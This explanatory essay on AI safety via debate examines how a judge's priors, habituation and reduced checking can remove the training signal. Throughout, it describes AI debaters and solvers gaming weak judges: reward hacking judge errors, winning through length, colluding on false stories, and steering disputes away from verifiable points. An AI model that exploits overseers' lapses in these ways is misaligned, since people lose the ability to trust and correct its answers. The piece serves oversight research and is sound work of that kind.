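# Judge bias in AI safety via debate: what happens when the judge expects good answers

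## How debate turns a judge's verdict into training

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, which looks for ways to train systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge picks a winner, and training makes the winner's behaviour more likely.

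In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the more familiar approach, people score a model's outputs and the model learns to produce outputs that score well. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. When they can't, it teaches the model to sound truthful whether or not it is. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) stresses this weakness. Debate tries to fix it by adding a second, equally capable system that is rewarded for exposing the first one's mistakes.

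### The rules of the game

In its simplest version the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum: each debater maximises its own chance of winning, and whatever one gains the other loses.

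The judge also needs instructions. Irving and colleagues give the example, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. A judge might well side with Bob at this point, since Bali is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob counters that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater can't think of another statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. It continues even if the judge feels sure, because the judge may have felt sure of Bali after the second statement and of Alaska after the third. Switching to Hawaii at the third turn should have lost Alice the debate, since Bali was by then a sufficient answer to Alaska. A debate therefore follows one line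 of dispute through an enormous tree of possible arguments, so it can be short.

The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that training will settle into an equilibrium (a state in which neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone) where both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. A refutation only hurts the liar's chances of winning if the judge recognises it as one, so whether the claim holds depends on the judge as well as the debaters.

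### From verdict to reward

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward for every attempt, and in debate the verdict determines that reward. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the human approving one of the answers and so allocating the reward to the system that produced it. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expect another model, trained to predict human verdicts, to judge most debates. That model would presumably learn the human judges' leanings along with their standards.

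One network usually plays both sides. This self-play keeps the debaters matched in strength, so that neither can tell lies that the other is too weak to refute, although one of them may still have to answer first. The debaters are deliberately set against each other because, if the rules rewarded both whenever both seemed honest, they could collude on stories that sound consistent but are false. After training, nobody has to run the debate. The user asks a question and takes the answer from step 2, so the verdicts matter because of the answers they have trained the network to give.

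In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times, and the solver and critic were each rewarded with their share of the votes. If the solver won six votes, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. (These rewards add up to one instead of zero, which leaves the incentives unchanged.) When the team trained the solver without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to exploit the judge's errors. With the critic, the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a solver rewarded using the true answers.

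In the same work's preliminary runs, which had no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem because the judge favored longer arguments. A solver in that position gets about as little reward for a right solution as for a wrong one, so it can learn nothing from the verdict.

### The training signal

What moves a learner is a difference in reward. Suppose a debater gives the true answer to some question with probability q and a false answer otherwise. Write R_true for the reward it can expect after the true answer, and R_false for the reward it can expect after the false one. Its expected reward is then

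q × R_true + (1 − q) × R_false,

and a small rise in q changes this sum in proportion to R_true − R_false. That difference is the training signal. When it is positive, learning pushes the debater towards the truth, and when it is negative, towards the falsehood. At zero there is no push in either direction, however high the two rewards are.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives an example in which a judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying system with probability 0.6. If those probabilities are the rewards, the training signal is the difference between them, 0.2. (The paper uses the difference of their logarithms, about 0.29, which always has the same sign as the plain difference.) If the judge instead believed both systems with probability 0.95, both would receive higher rewards, but the signal would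 be zero.

When one debater argues for the truth and the other for a falsehood, their rewards sum to 1. If the judge gives the true side 0.8, the false side gets 0.2, and the signal is the difference, 0.6. A judge who decides by coin toss gives each side 0.5 on average, so the signal is zero.

### Who picks the answers

Under the 2018 rules, the debaters choose their own answers to an open question, a format called free-answer debate. Irving and colleagues consider it an advantage that the rules don't force any debater to lie, because training then doesn't reward a system specifically for fooling the judge.

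In a yes/no debate, the experimenter assigns each debater one of two possible answers to a question. Most experiments take this form or something close to it, partly because testing whether lies lose requires someone to argue for the false answer. Michael and colleagues, for instance, recruited people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to argue over hard reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had the whole story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal.

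Training cannot make a debater with an assigned answer switch to the true one. It can only teach the debater to argue its side better, and the training signal measures how much being on the right side helps. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, abramdemski (2020) concludes that it no longer makes sense to talk about a truth-telling equilibrium in such debates. What matters is whether they typically expose false claims, given enough time.

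In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it, but there is no opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a comparison for debate and had the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, to set the judge's prior (the probability the judge gives to an answer being right before reading any argument) at 50%, as in their debates. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In a variant called open consultancy, the system chooses which answer to defend. Everyday chatbot use is close to this, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge.

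### Accurate verdicts can carry no signal

Most experiments have rated these arrangements by how often the judge ends up with the right answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that a judge can score well on this measure while providing no oversight. They imagine an arrangement in which the system picks any answer it likes and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time, so a judge who accepted everything would be more than 90% accurate. But the system would receive the same reward for a wrong answer as for a right one, so the training signal would be zero.

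The same thing happens in a milder form with 0.8 and 0.6, if those numbers are the shares of consultancies in which the judge sides with a truthful and a lying consultant, respectively. If the consultant defends the true answer half the time, the judge is right in 80% of the truthful cases and 40% of the others, or 60% overall. If the consultant defends the true answer 90% of the time, accuracy rises to 76%. The signal is 0.2 in both cases because it depends on how differently the judge treats true and false answers, while accuracy also depends on how good the answers already are.

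*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports something similar. In its open consultancies, the consultant chose the correct answer on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, and judges were about equally convinced whether the choice was right or wrong. On tasks where the judge could not see the source text, open consultancy still produced more accurate verdicts than debates in which one debater chose its answer and the other had to oppose it. But the judges in those debates were much better at noticing a wrong choice, though somewhat worse when the choice was right. For training, the debates look preferable despite their lower accuracy. This is indirect evidence about training, because the models were only prompted, not trained on the verdicts.

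Accuracy and signal coincide in one arrangement, a debate between identical debaters who make their statements simultaneously. The judge then reads the same transcript whichever debater argues for the true answer. If the judge gives the true answer probability p, the false answer gets 1 − p, and the signal is 2p − 1. In consultancy, the judge hears the cases for the true and false answers on separate occasions, so the two probabilities need not add up to one.

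A positive signal also doesn't prove that the arguments influenced the judge. If a judge ignores the arguments and reports the prior, the system is rewarded most for saying whatever the judge already believes. The signal is then positive on questions the judge had right from the start and negative on those the judge had wrong, which are the ones where help was needed. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used such a judge as a baseline in a small trial with 100 questions. Debate gave a stronger signal than this baseline, and consultancy gave a weaker one.

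### The judge in the theory and the judge in the chair

In the theoretical case for debate, the judge has no prior expectations about the answer. Irving and colleagues replace the human with a fixed algorithm that runs in a reasonable time, reads a statement and returns one bit, true or false. They show that if the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, this judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory and unlimited time. If the same judge checks the work of a single system with no opponent, it can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions can be verified quickly.

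Their example of counting prime numbers shows how little the judge has to do. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She must split the seven between the two halves of the range, and claims four from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the two. Alice splits again, into one prime in 12 and 13 and one in 14 and 15. Bob challenges the second of these, and Alice has to commit to 15 being prime. The judge divides 15 by 3 and Bob wins. The judge only had to check that Alice's figures added up at each step and test one number. Doubling the range adds only one round, so the method works for ranges far too large for anyone to count through.

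Nothing else affects the verdict, so it would be the same if Alice had been right in the previous thousand debates, or if seven had looked like a very plausible number. The first experiment on debate also used a judge of this kind, an image classifier that identified handwritten digits from six pixels chosen by the debaters. The debaters could easily get it to mistake a 4 for a 9, but its weaknesses stayed the same from one game to the next. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater chose the pixels.

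The theory's assumption about debaters has received more attention than its assumption about judges. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), for example, notes that it is unclear whether debate will work when the debaters' computing power is limited. The assumption about judges is at least as strong, because people already have opinions about the subject and about how reliable the system is. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied their paper, acknowledges that people may be poor judges for this reason. Trust in the speaker also matters. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which judges agreed with a consultant more often as the consultant grew stronger, and became less accurate as a result.

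Experimenters have mostly kept judges from expecting good answers. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the debates were about fiction the judges had not read, so the judges' priors lay between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used the judge's confidence as the reward, and training the debaters raised judge accuracy by four points. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, had at first agreed with consultants 72% of the time although only half of them were right, so the researchers retrained it on human verdicts until its confidence better matched the even odds. In DeepMind's 2026 run, the judge's weights were frozen, so repeatedly seeing good solutions could not change how it judged.

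These are sensible ways to isolate the effect of argument, but they mean that the encouraging results come from judges with little reason to expect either side to be right. A human judge late in a successful training run, by contrast, has read many debates in which the answers were mostly good. If that judge expects the next answer to be good too, does a true answer still earn more reward than a false one?

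## When the judge knows who answered first

The rules of free-answer debate can give the judge a reason to expect one side to be right. In the holiday example, Alice answers before Bob. If she names a poor destination, Bob can name a better one and win. So if both play well, Alice names the best destination, and Bob can't name a better one. A judge who understands the game can work this out before reading any arguments.

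The researcher Abram Demski raised this problem on 15 July 2020. He grants that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but still doubts that debate works, because of the judge.

The problem Demski describes arises only if the rules push the second debater to disagree. Irving and colleagues allow both debaters to give the same answer, so Bob could agree with Alice. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, argued similarly in the thread that if the judge tossed a coin between identical answers, both debaters would do best to tell the truth. Demski replied that identical answers produce no training signal. He had understood ties to go to the first debater, which pushes the second towards a different answer. If the first has already taken the best answer, the second is left with a plausible lie. Kosoy expected the learning algorithm to keep exploring after a tie, but granted that neither debater would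 then have a reason to attack the other's answer. Since debate relies on those attacks, its designers have good reason to write rules that encourage disagreement.

### Trusting and distrusting judges

Demski wants a policy for judging debates to make truth-telling the equilibrium and to reward progress before the debaters get there. A real person also has to be able to stick to the policy, both while the system performs badly and once it performs well. Demski argues that the obvious policy, which he calls honest judging, fails both early and late in training. Under this policy, the judge reads the debate and sides with whichever answer seems more likely to be true.

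His test case is adding up a long list of numbers for a judge who can only add two at a time. The debaters are supposed to learn the halving method from the prime-counting example and apply it until two numbers remain. A list of 1,024 numbers takes nine halvings.

Early in training, neither debater is reliable, so the judge gives little weight to a claim about half the list or to the opponent's denial. A debater that happens to try the method therefore gains little from it. Catching the opponent in a lie doesn't help much either, because if both debaters make false statements all the time, one more from Alice is hardly evidence that Bob's total is correct. An honest judge also gives no credit for a better argument that leaves the judge's opinion unchanged, so the debaters get no reward for partial progress.

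Now suppose the debaters have mastered the method but the judge still distrusts them. The judge sees a series of totals that are impossible to check, followed by one easily checked sum of two numbers. Unless the judge trusts the other totals, that sum is almost no evidence about the whole list.

A trusting judge late in training has the opposite problem. It expects the first debater to be right, so it assumes the second debater's objections are probably lies. Even proof that the first debater said something false may not change the verdict, because the error could be a slip that doesn't affect the answer. The judge has no experience with such cases, since the first debater isn't supposed to lie by this stage. A false answer from the first debater would therefore win about as easily as a true one.

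Demski leaves open the possibility that a moderately trusting judge would avoid both failures, but he wants to see an argument for it.

### The sum that nobody supports

Demski also tries a stricter rule, under which the first debater to say something the judge recognises as false loses. If neither does, the judge goes back to honest judging. Demski uses a short comic dialogue about the list of numbers to show how this rule fails.

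The first debater says the total is 92 and offers no support. The second says it is 91, with 50 from the first half of the list and 41 from the second. The first calls this a lie but won't say where the error is. The second objects that debaters are supposed to support their claims with further claims that the opponent can attack, and the first answers that the rules don't require it. The debate is too short for anyone to add up all the numbers, so the judge has to rely on trust, and trusts the debater who had first pick of the answers. When the second debater complains, the first dismisses the complaint as another trick from a debater who is forced to lie, and the first debater wins.

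The second debater did what the theory requires, but this only gave its opponent more statements to attack. Demski never says which total is correct, and this judge's verdict doesn't depend on which one is. The dialogue is a thought experiment that assumes the judge's trust outweighs anything the debaters say. How much trust that takes depends on how informative the arguments are.

### What a strong prior does to the reward

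The following numbers are made up for illustration. Suppose that exactly one of the two answers is right and that the arguments, as the judge reads them, point to the right one 90% of the time. A judge with a prior of 50% follows the arguments. The first debater then wins 90% of the time with a true answer and 10% of the time with a false one, so the training signal is 0.8.

If the judge's prior is 95% that the first answer is right, the odds are 19 to 1. Arguments that are right 90% of the time shift the odds by a factor of nine. If they point against the first answer, the odds fall to about 2.1 to 1, and the judge still gives the first answer a 68% chance of being right. The first debater therefore wins whichever answer the arguments support, and the signal is zero.

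The reward could instead be the probability that the judge states at the end. The signal then shrinks gradually as the prior rises. With a prior of 95%, a true answer earns 0.96 on average and a false one 0.71. That difference of 0.25 compares with 0.64 when the prior is 50%.

| Prior for the first answer | Judge's probability if the arguments support it | Judge's probability if they go against it | Accuracy of verdicts | Signal if the reward is the verdict | Signal if the reward is the probability |
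|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 80% | 97% | 31% | 90% | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 95% | 99% | 68% | 95% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 92% | 99% | 0 | 0.07 |

The accuracy figures hold only if the first answer is right as often as the judge expects. If so, always siding with the first debater gives the correct verdict 95% of the time, while following the arguments alone does so only 90% of the time, so a judge who wants to reach correct verdicts is right to use the prior. The trainer, however, needs verdicts that respond to the arguments.

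As with open consultancy, accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. For a similar reason, *When does debate help a weak judge?* scores correct and incorrect verdicts separately, then averages the two scores.

When the reward is the verdict, the training signal stays at 0.8 until the judge's prior passes 90%, then vanishes. Contrary arguments can overturn the prior only if the judge reads them more reliably than the first debater answers. If the judge's expectations keep pace with the debater's record, training improves the answers until about 90% are right and then stops improving them. If the answers get worse by chance, the signal returns. But if the judge's expectations lag and the judge goes on trusting a debater that has deteriorated, no training signal corrects the debater.

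With a prior of 95%, the second debater loses every time, even when it has the true answer and a sound refutation, so it has no incentive to refute anything. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose for a while to a debater that has gone back to lying. A judge who always sides with the first answer would make the forgetting more likely, since debaters would get no reward for exposing a lie.

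The judge in this example is equally good at reading arguments in every row of the table. Debate training updates only the debaters, and *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* notes that researchers usually think of the judge as fixed. But a judge whose skill is fixed can still provide a strong signal at the start of training and none at the end, because it learns what to expect.

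### Treating unchallenged statements as defensible

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 proposal, replied in the same thread the next day. He wrote that the judge should consider what the opponent chose not to challenge. If a debate of length N + 1 ends without anyone challenging a statement, the judge should assume that the debater who made it could have defended it in a further debate of length N. If no time remains for a challenge, the judge makes a best guess.

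This addresses the problem in the dialogue fairly directly. The second debater says that the two halves of the list add up to 50 and 41, so the first can no longer just call the answer a lie. It has to challenge one of the two figures, and the debate then turns to that half. If it challenges neither, the judge takes both figures as defensible, adds them to get 91, and rules for the second debater. Christiano says in a follow-up that a debater who justifies an answer beats one who neither justifies its own nor challenges the other's justification.

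He concedes that the assumption is false early in training. Even late in training, an unchallenged statement only shows that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge. He says the open research question is how much a judge may infer when two conflicting answers are both defensible. He didn't think the lack of more precise rules was the bottleneck at the time. OpenAI was telling its judges to assume both answers were reasonable, and the more helpful debater usually won.

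The judge's prior matters again at the last step, when the judge has to guess. Christiano says short debates are supposed to end in the judge's priors, with low confidence about anything that is hard to establish directly. How much harm this does depends on what the debaters are disputing by then. If they are disputing the sum of two numbers, the judge can check it almost perfectly. A check that is right 99.9% of the time shifts the odds by a factor of 999, which can reduce a prior of 95% to about 2%. If they are disputing whether one cause of a war mattered more than another, the judge may have little to go on except which debater is usually right.

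A dishonest debater can also try to keep the dispute from reaching anything that can be checked. Demski worries about circular arguments too long for the debate to expose, and about claims made too late for anyone to attack. He suggests preventing the second tactic by ending debates at random, so that every statement gets the same expected amount of further scrutiny.

### Telling the judge that one debater is honest

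Christiano also pointed Demski to the rules OpenAI had been using in its experiments. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes this work from the second half of 2019. People stood in for the AI systems and debated short physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The judge had ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, but its early free-form debates didn't work reliably, partly because dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points.

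The team therefore gave the debates more structure. In each round, both debaters state their arguments at the same time and then object to parts of each other's. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

The judge's instructions say that both debaters are trying to be convincing, but exactly one is trying to be helpful and truthful. If a debate ends early because the debaters have conceded all the objections, the judge should assume that a debate about any one of those objections would more likely than not have shown it to be valid, and that there are no other obvious objections.

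The instruction about honesty makes a proven lie far more damaging. Without it, in Demski's account, the judge can excuse a false statement by the first debater as an irrelevant slip. If one debater never lies, a debater caught lying must be the dishonest one, and the judge should rule against it even with a prior of 99% in its favor. The judge's task also becomes easier, because looking for evidence of a lie is simpler than weighing two whole arguments.

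But the instruction doesn't say which debater is honest. A judge who knows that the first debater could choose any answer might reason that one of the two is honest and the first has the better answer, so the second must be lying. Telling this judge that exactly one debater is honest would strengthen the prior. OpenAI's judges had little reason to think this way, since the sides were fixed in advance and the debaters argued simultaneously.

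Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the two trained debaters may both be dishonest. They argue that honesty is still the best strategy if it beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, however the judge treats debates between two liars. But they add that this may not be enough for training. If the judge rewards only complete honesty, a debater that lies slightly less may earn nothing extra, and so may never learn to be honest.

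Recent evidence suggests that incentives that are good in theory don't guarantee good training. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) studies a related game in which one system argues and another estimates how likely its claims are to be true. In the experiments, the trained systems exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed no information. The experiments didn't test judges who know who answered first, but they are a reason not to rely only on an argument about optimal play.

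Barnes and colleagues were also fairly sure that their instruction about conceded objections misdescribed what the judge should infer. A debater with a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection that has a better chance than that, even a poor one. An honest opponent who is well ahead may concede the objection because contesting it would be riskier than carrying on, so the concession doesn't show that the objection was sound.

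### Can judges set aside what they know?

Christiano saw no lasting conflict between following such rules and judging honestly. If debate works, the better answer wins, and a judge who believes that debate works will also honestly believe that answer. This describes a debate in which the first debater told the truth, but the training signal also depends on what happens when the first answer is false.

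In the example with a prior of 95%, the arguments then usually favour the second debater, but the judge still gives the first a 68% probability of being right. To preserve the signal, the judge has to rule for the side that is probably wrong. Christiano's rule and OpenAI's instructions avoid this when the debaters can narrow their dispute to something the judge can verify, because the evidence is then strong enough to change the judge's mind. Otherwise, the judge has to ignore relevant knowledge to follow them. OpenAI's experiments don't show whether people can do that, because the debaters' sides were fixed.

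In a follow-up essay, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski calls it "strange behavior" for a judge to assume that at least one debater is honest and therefore accept claims about large computations until someone refutes them. He would have the judge assess each new statement on its merits. Under his rules, a debater gains one point for an apparently decisive refutation, loses two for being refuted, and can concede at any time.

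If debaters can concede, the judge has less reason to assume that whoever speaks second is lying. A second debater with nothing better to offer can give up, so one who carries on may well have found a real flaw. Under this scoring, however, a debater gains by pointing out a lie only if the refutation is more than twice as likely to succeed as to be refuted in turn. Demski also acknowledges in a later edit that if a debater can always find a convincing dishonest reply, no human judge could distinguish an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one.

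Another option is to let the judge keep the prior and correct for it afterwards. Irving and colleagues expected that going first might be an advantage or a disadvantage, and one of their remedies comes from the board game Go, where the second player receives 6.5 extra points. In the example, a similar rule could let the first debater win only if the judge ends up more than 80% sure of its answer. With a prior of 95%, supporting arguments raise the judge's confidence to 99% and contrary ones lower it to 68%, so the first debater again wins 90% of the time with a true answer and 10% of the time with a false one, which restores the signal to 0.8.

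This works in theory because the arguments still affect the judge's confidence, even when they don't change the verdict. But with a prior of 99%, the bar has to be between 92% and 99.9%, and people probably can't report their confidence that precisely. Irving and colleagues were unsure how to ask judges for graded scores. They also suggest running each debate twice with the roles reversed, so that each debater goes first once. A preference for the first answer should then roughly cancel out, but the judge has to read twice as much.

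Their remaining suggestion is for the debaters to make their statements at the same time. If they also give their answers at the same time, the judge has no first debater to trust. The two may then give the same answer, especially if one network plays both sides. Kosoy also thought that, even in a symmetric debate, a judge who has seen many good answers might get used to giving high scores and stop scrutinising the arguments.

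## How a judge gets used to good answers

Kosoy raised this problem in the discussion that abramdemski started, in a comment under her answer of 18 July 2020. She had just proposed that the judge give a probability p1 that the first debater's answer is right and a separate probability p2 that the second debater's is. The first debater would earn p1 − p2, and the second p2 − p1. The scheme lets both debaters answer at once, but she saw that a judge used to good answers might still score both highly without much scrutiny.

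Irving and colleagues treat each debate as an independent game. Habituation, a judge's loss of scrutiny after a long run of good answers, makes the games dependent, because the quality of earlier answers affects how closely the judge reads the current debate.

### Why symmetry doesn't help

Suppose the judge reads a debate carefully with probability r, and otherwise gives both answers 0.95 unread. After a careful reading, a true answer gets 0.9 on average and a false one 0.2. A true answer can then expect a score of

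0.9r + 0.95(1 − r),

and a false one

0.2r + 0.95(1 − r).

The second term is the same in both, so the training signal is 0.7r. It is 0.7 if the judge reads every debate, 0.07 if the judge reads one in ten, and zero if the judge reads none. Subtracting the opponent's score doesn't change the signal, because that score stays the same when a debater switches its own answer.

The remedies for a judge who trusts the first answer, such as running the debate twice with the roles reversed, correct a preference for one side. They don't help with a habituated judge, who prefers neither side. Raising the bar for a win doesn't help either. It worked in the earlier example because contrary arguments lowered the judge's confidence from 95% to 68%, but arguments don't lower the confidence of a judge who hasn't read them.

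Handing most of the judging to a model that predicts human verdicts only postpones the problem. Boredom doesn't affect the model, but the model learns from people's verdicts. If those people have begun to approve everything, the model can't learn from their newer verdicts how to tell good answers from bad ones.

### Learning, saving effort and losing attention

A judge who gives nearly every answer a high score may have reasonably concluded from past answers that most are good, may have decided that checking isn't worth the effort, or may have stopped paying attention without noticing. The scores look the same in all three cases, but the damage to training differs.

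After seeing 98 good answers in a row, a judge who learns from the record can use Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, to estimate a 99% chance that the next answer is good. The judge still reads the debate, but if the arguments about each answer point the right way 90% of the time, as in the earlier example, unfavourable arguments lower the judge's confidence in an answer only to 92%. With separate scores, the signal is therefore just 0.07.

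But the signal recovers if the judge has to pick a winner. The record doesn't favour either debater, so a little more doubt about one answer is enough to decide the debate. If the judge settles ties by coin toss, a true answer wins half the time against another true answer, while a false answer wins only 10% of the time against a true one. That gives a signal of 0.4, however good the record is. So in a symmetric debate, a judge who merely expects good answers does limited harm.

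A judge may also check less to save effort. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, found that people adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Repeated success made further checking seem less valuable. Some participants said they deliberately checked less so they could focus on other things, so the researchers don't always regard reduced oversight as a sign of indiscriminate trust.

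A judge whose attention has lapsed still intends to check answers and may believe they have done so. Experimenters have measured such lapses in people who check mostly correct work, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. It concludes that verifying very accurate output may take more work than verifying less accurate output.

One way to tell the three apart is to ask judges whether they read the last debate carefully. A judge who has learned from the record truthfully says yes. A judge who is saving effort knows the answer is no, though a paid judge may not admit it. A judge whose attention has lapsed mistakenly says yes. Behaviour is a less reliable guide. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* mentioned asking fewer substantive follow-up questions, skimming summaries and approving commands without reading them, but no single behaviour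 consistently indicated good or bad oversight.

In practice the causes mix. One participant said that being in a rush made them "more mindless", but also described choosing to be less engaged when a task didn't deserve the effort. Another began checking again after the AI cited an article that didn't exist, an error that was easy to recognise once somebody looked for the article. Debate is meant for questions on which a judge may never find such clear evidence that an answer is wrong.

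### When checking stops being worth the effort

The decision to save effort is the easiest of the three to calculate. In this illustration, checking an answer costs the judge 1, missing a bad answer costs 100, and a check catches 90% of bad answers. If a share x of the answers are bad, a check saves 0.9 × 100 × x on average. It is worth its cost only if

90x > 1,

or when more than about 1.1% of the answers are bad. At 5%, a check saves 4.5 and is clearly worthwhile. At 1%, it saves 0.9, and a judge who weighs each check on its own merits will stop.

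The figure of 100 applies only if the judge feels all the harm from a mistake, and a paid judge probably doesn't. If the judge loses only 10 by missing a bad answer, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 11% of the answers are bad. The judge also doesn't bear all the harm to training, because one wrong verdict affects answers that the system will later give to other people.

Paying judges for accuracy becomes expensive for the same reason. Suppose a judge earns a bonus whenever their final answer is correct. When 10% of the AI's answers are bad, checking raises the chance of the bonus by nine percentage points, so the bonus must be about 11 times the cost of checking to cover it. When 1% are bad, it must be 111 times the cost, and at 0.1%, 1,111 times. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy,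 the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort rises without limit as the AI's errors become rarer, though a rule more elaborate than a fixed bonus might slow the growth. They propose planting errors so that the reward for checking no longer depends on the AI's own error rate.

Real judges can also vary how long they check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a worker who chooses how long to check, and finds that the worker always checks less when they believe the error rate is lower. In the basic version of the model, each extra minute of checking catches the same fraction of the remaining errors. The best checking time then shrinks as the AI improves, by just enough to keep the rate of missed errors constant, at 0.85% with the paper's numbers.

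So the worker catches a smaller share of the bad answers as the answers improve. If 10% of answers are bad, the worker catches about 92% of them, and the ones that get through make up 0.85% of all answers. At 2% the worker catches 58%, at 1% only 15%, and at 0.85% the worker stops checking. If a judge behaved like this, its signal would fade gradually as the answers improved, without the judge ever deciding to stop reading.

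### The inspection game

When the judge doesn't check answers, bad ones can get more reward than good ones, because a false answer can be as confident or flattering as the debater likes, while an honest one has to stay within the evidence. Suppose a good answer gets a reward of 0.8 whether or not the judge checks it, and a bad answer gets 0.9 unless the judge catches it, in which case it gets 0. With no checking, the signal (the good answer's reward minus the bad answer's) is −0.1, so training favours bad answers. If the judge checks everything and catches 90% of the bad answers, a bad answer gets 0.09 on average and the signal is 0.71.

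Neither checking every answer nor checking none is stable. When the judge checks every answer, bad answers become rare, and once they fall below 1.1% the judge has no reason to continue. When it stops, bad answers become more common until checking is worthwhile again.

Game theorists call this an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether somebody else is following the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to work on arms control in the 1960s. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) applies it to Munich's public transport, where ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. A single inspector would collect plenty of fines because many passengers would travel without a ticket, but if inspectors checked everyone, everyone would pay and there would be no fines.

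The only equilibrium lies in between, with each side acting unpredictably and at a rate that makes the other indifferent. The judge is indifferent when a check saves exactly what it costs, which happens when 1.1% of answers are bad. The debater is indifferent when good and bad answers earn the same. If the judge checks a share y of the answers, this requires

0.9 × (1 − 0.9y) = 0.8,

so y is about 12%. At this point the training signal is zero, because that is what the debater's indifference means. Training can't push the share of bad answers permanently below 1.1% as long as the judge decides about each check separately.

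Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) popularized an odd consequence of this, that a harsher penalty reduces enforcement but leaves the rate of violations unchanged. If the penalty for being caught doubled, the judge would check only 6% of answers, and 1.1% would still be bad. Making checks easier does reduce bad answers, and an opponent can do this by pointing to the exact flaw so that the judge doesn't have to search for it. If this cut the effort of a check from 1 to 0.1, the judge would have reason to check until only 0.11% of answers were bad. This is an advantage of debate over consultancy, as long as the opponent still looks for flaws and the judge still reads what the opponent found.

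People don't follow the theory exactly. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play an inspection game for 30 rounds. Half could steal from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect them. In theory, a harsher penalty should have reduced inspections from 83% to 20% and left thefts at 50%. In the experiment, thefts also fell, and inspections fell less than predicted. An experiment in *Encouraging compliance* (2014) also found that fines work.

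Judges may likewise keep checking when, by the calculation, they should stop, and this would preserve some of the signal. But the inspectors in Rauhut and Junker's study learned after every round whether the person they were matched with had stolen anything, even if they hadn't inspected. Judges of hard questions don't learn whether the answers they accept without checking were right.

Training also needn't end at the equilibrium. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) model citizens and inspectors who copy whoever is doing better. In very large populations, crime and inspection circle around the equilibrium without settling. In small ones, chance eventually eliminates one behaviour on each side. When inspectors are extremely scarce and crime starts below the level that makes inspection worthwhile, every citizen in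 the model ends up a criminal.

A few human judges overseeing a vast number of mostly good answers are in a similar position, except that a person who stops reading the answers can start again. In the model, inspectors only copy each other, so inspection can't return once they have all given it up.

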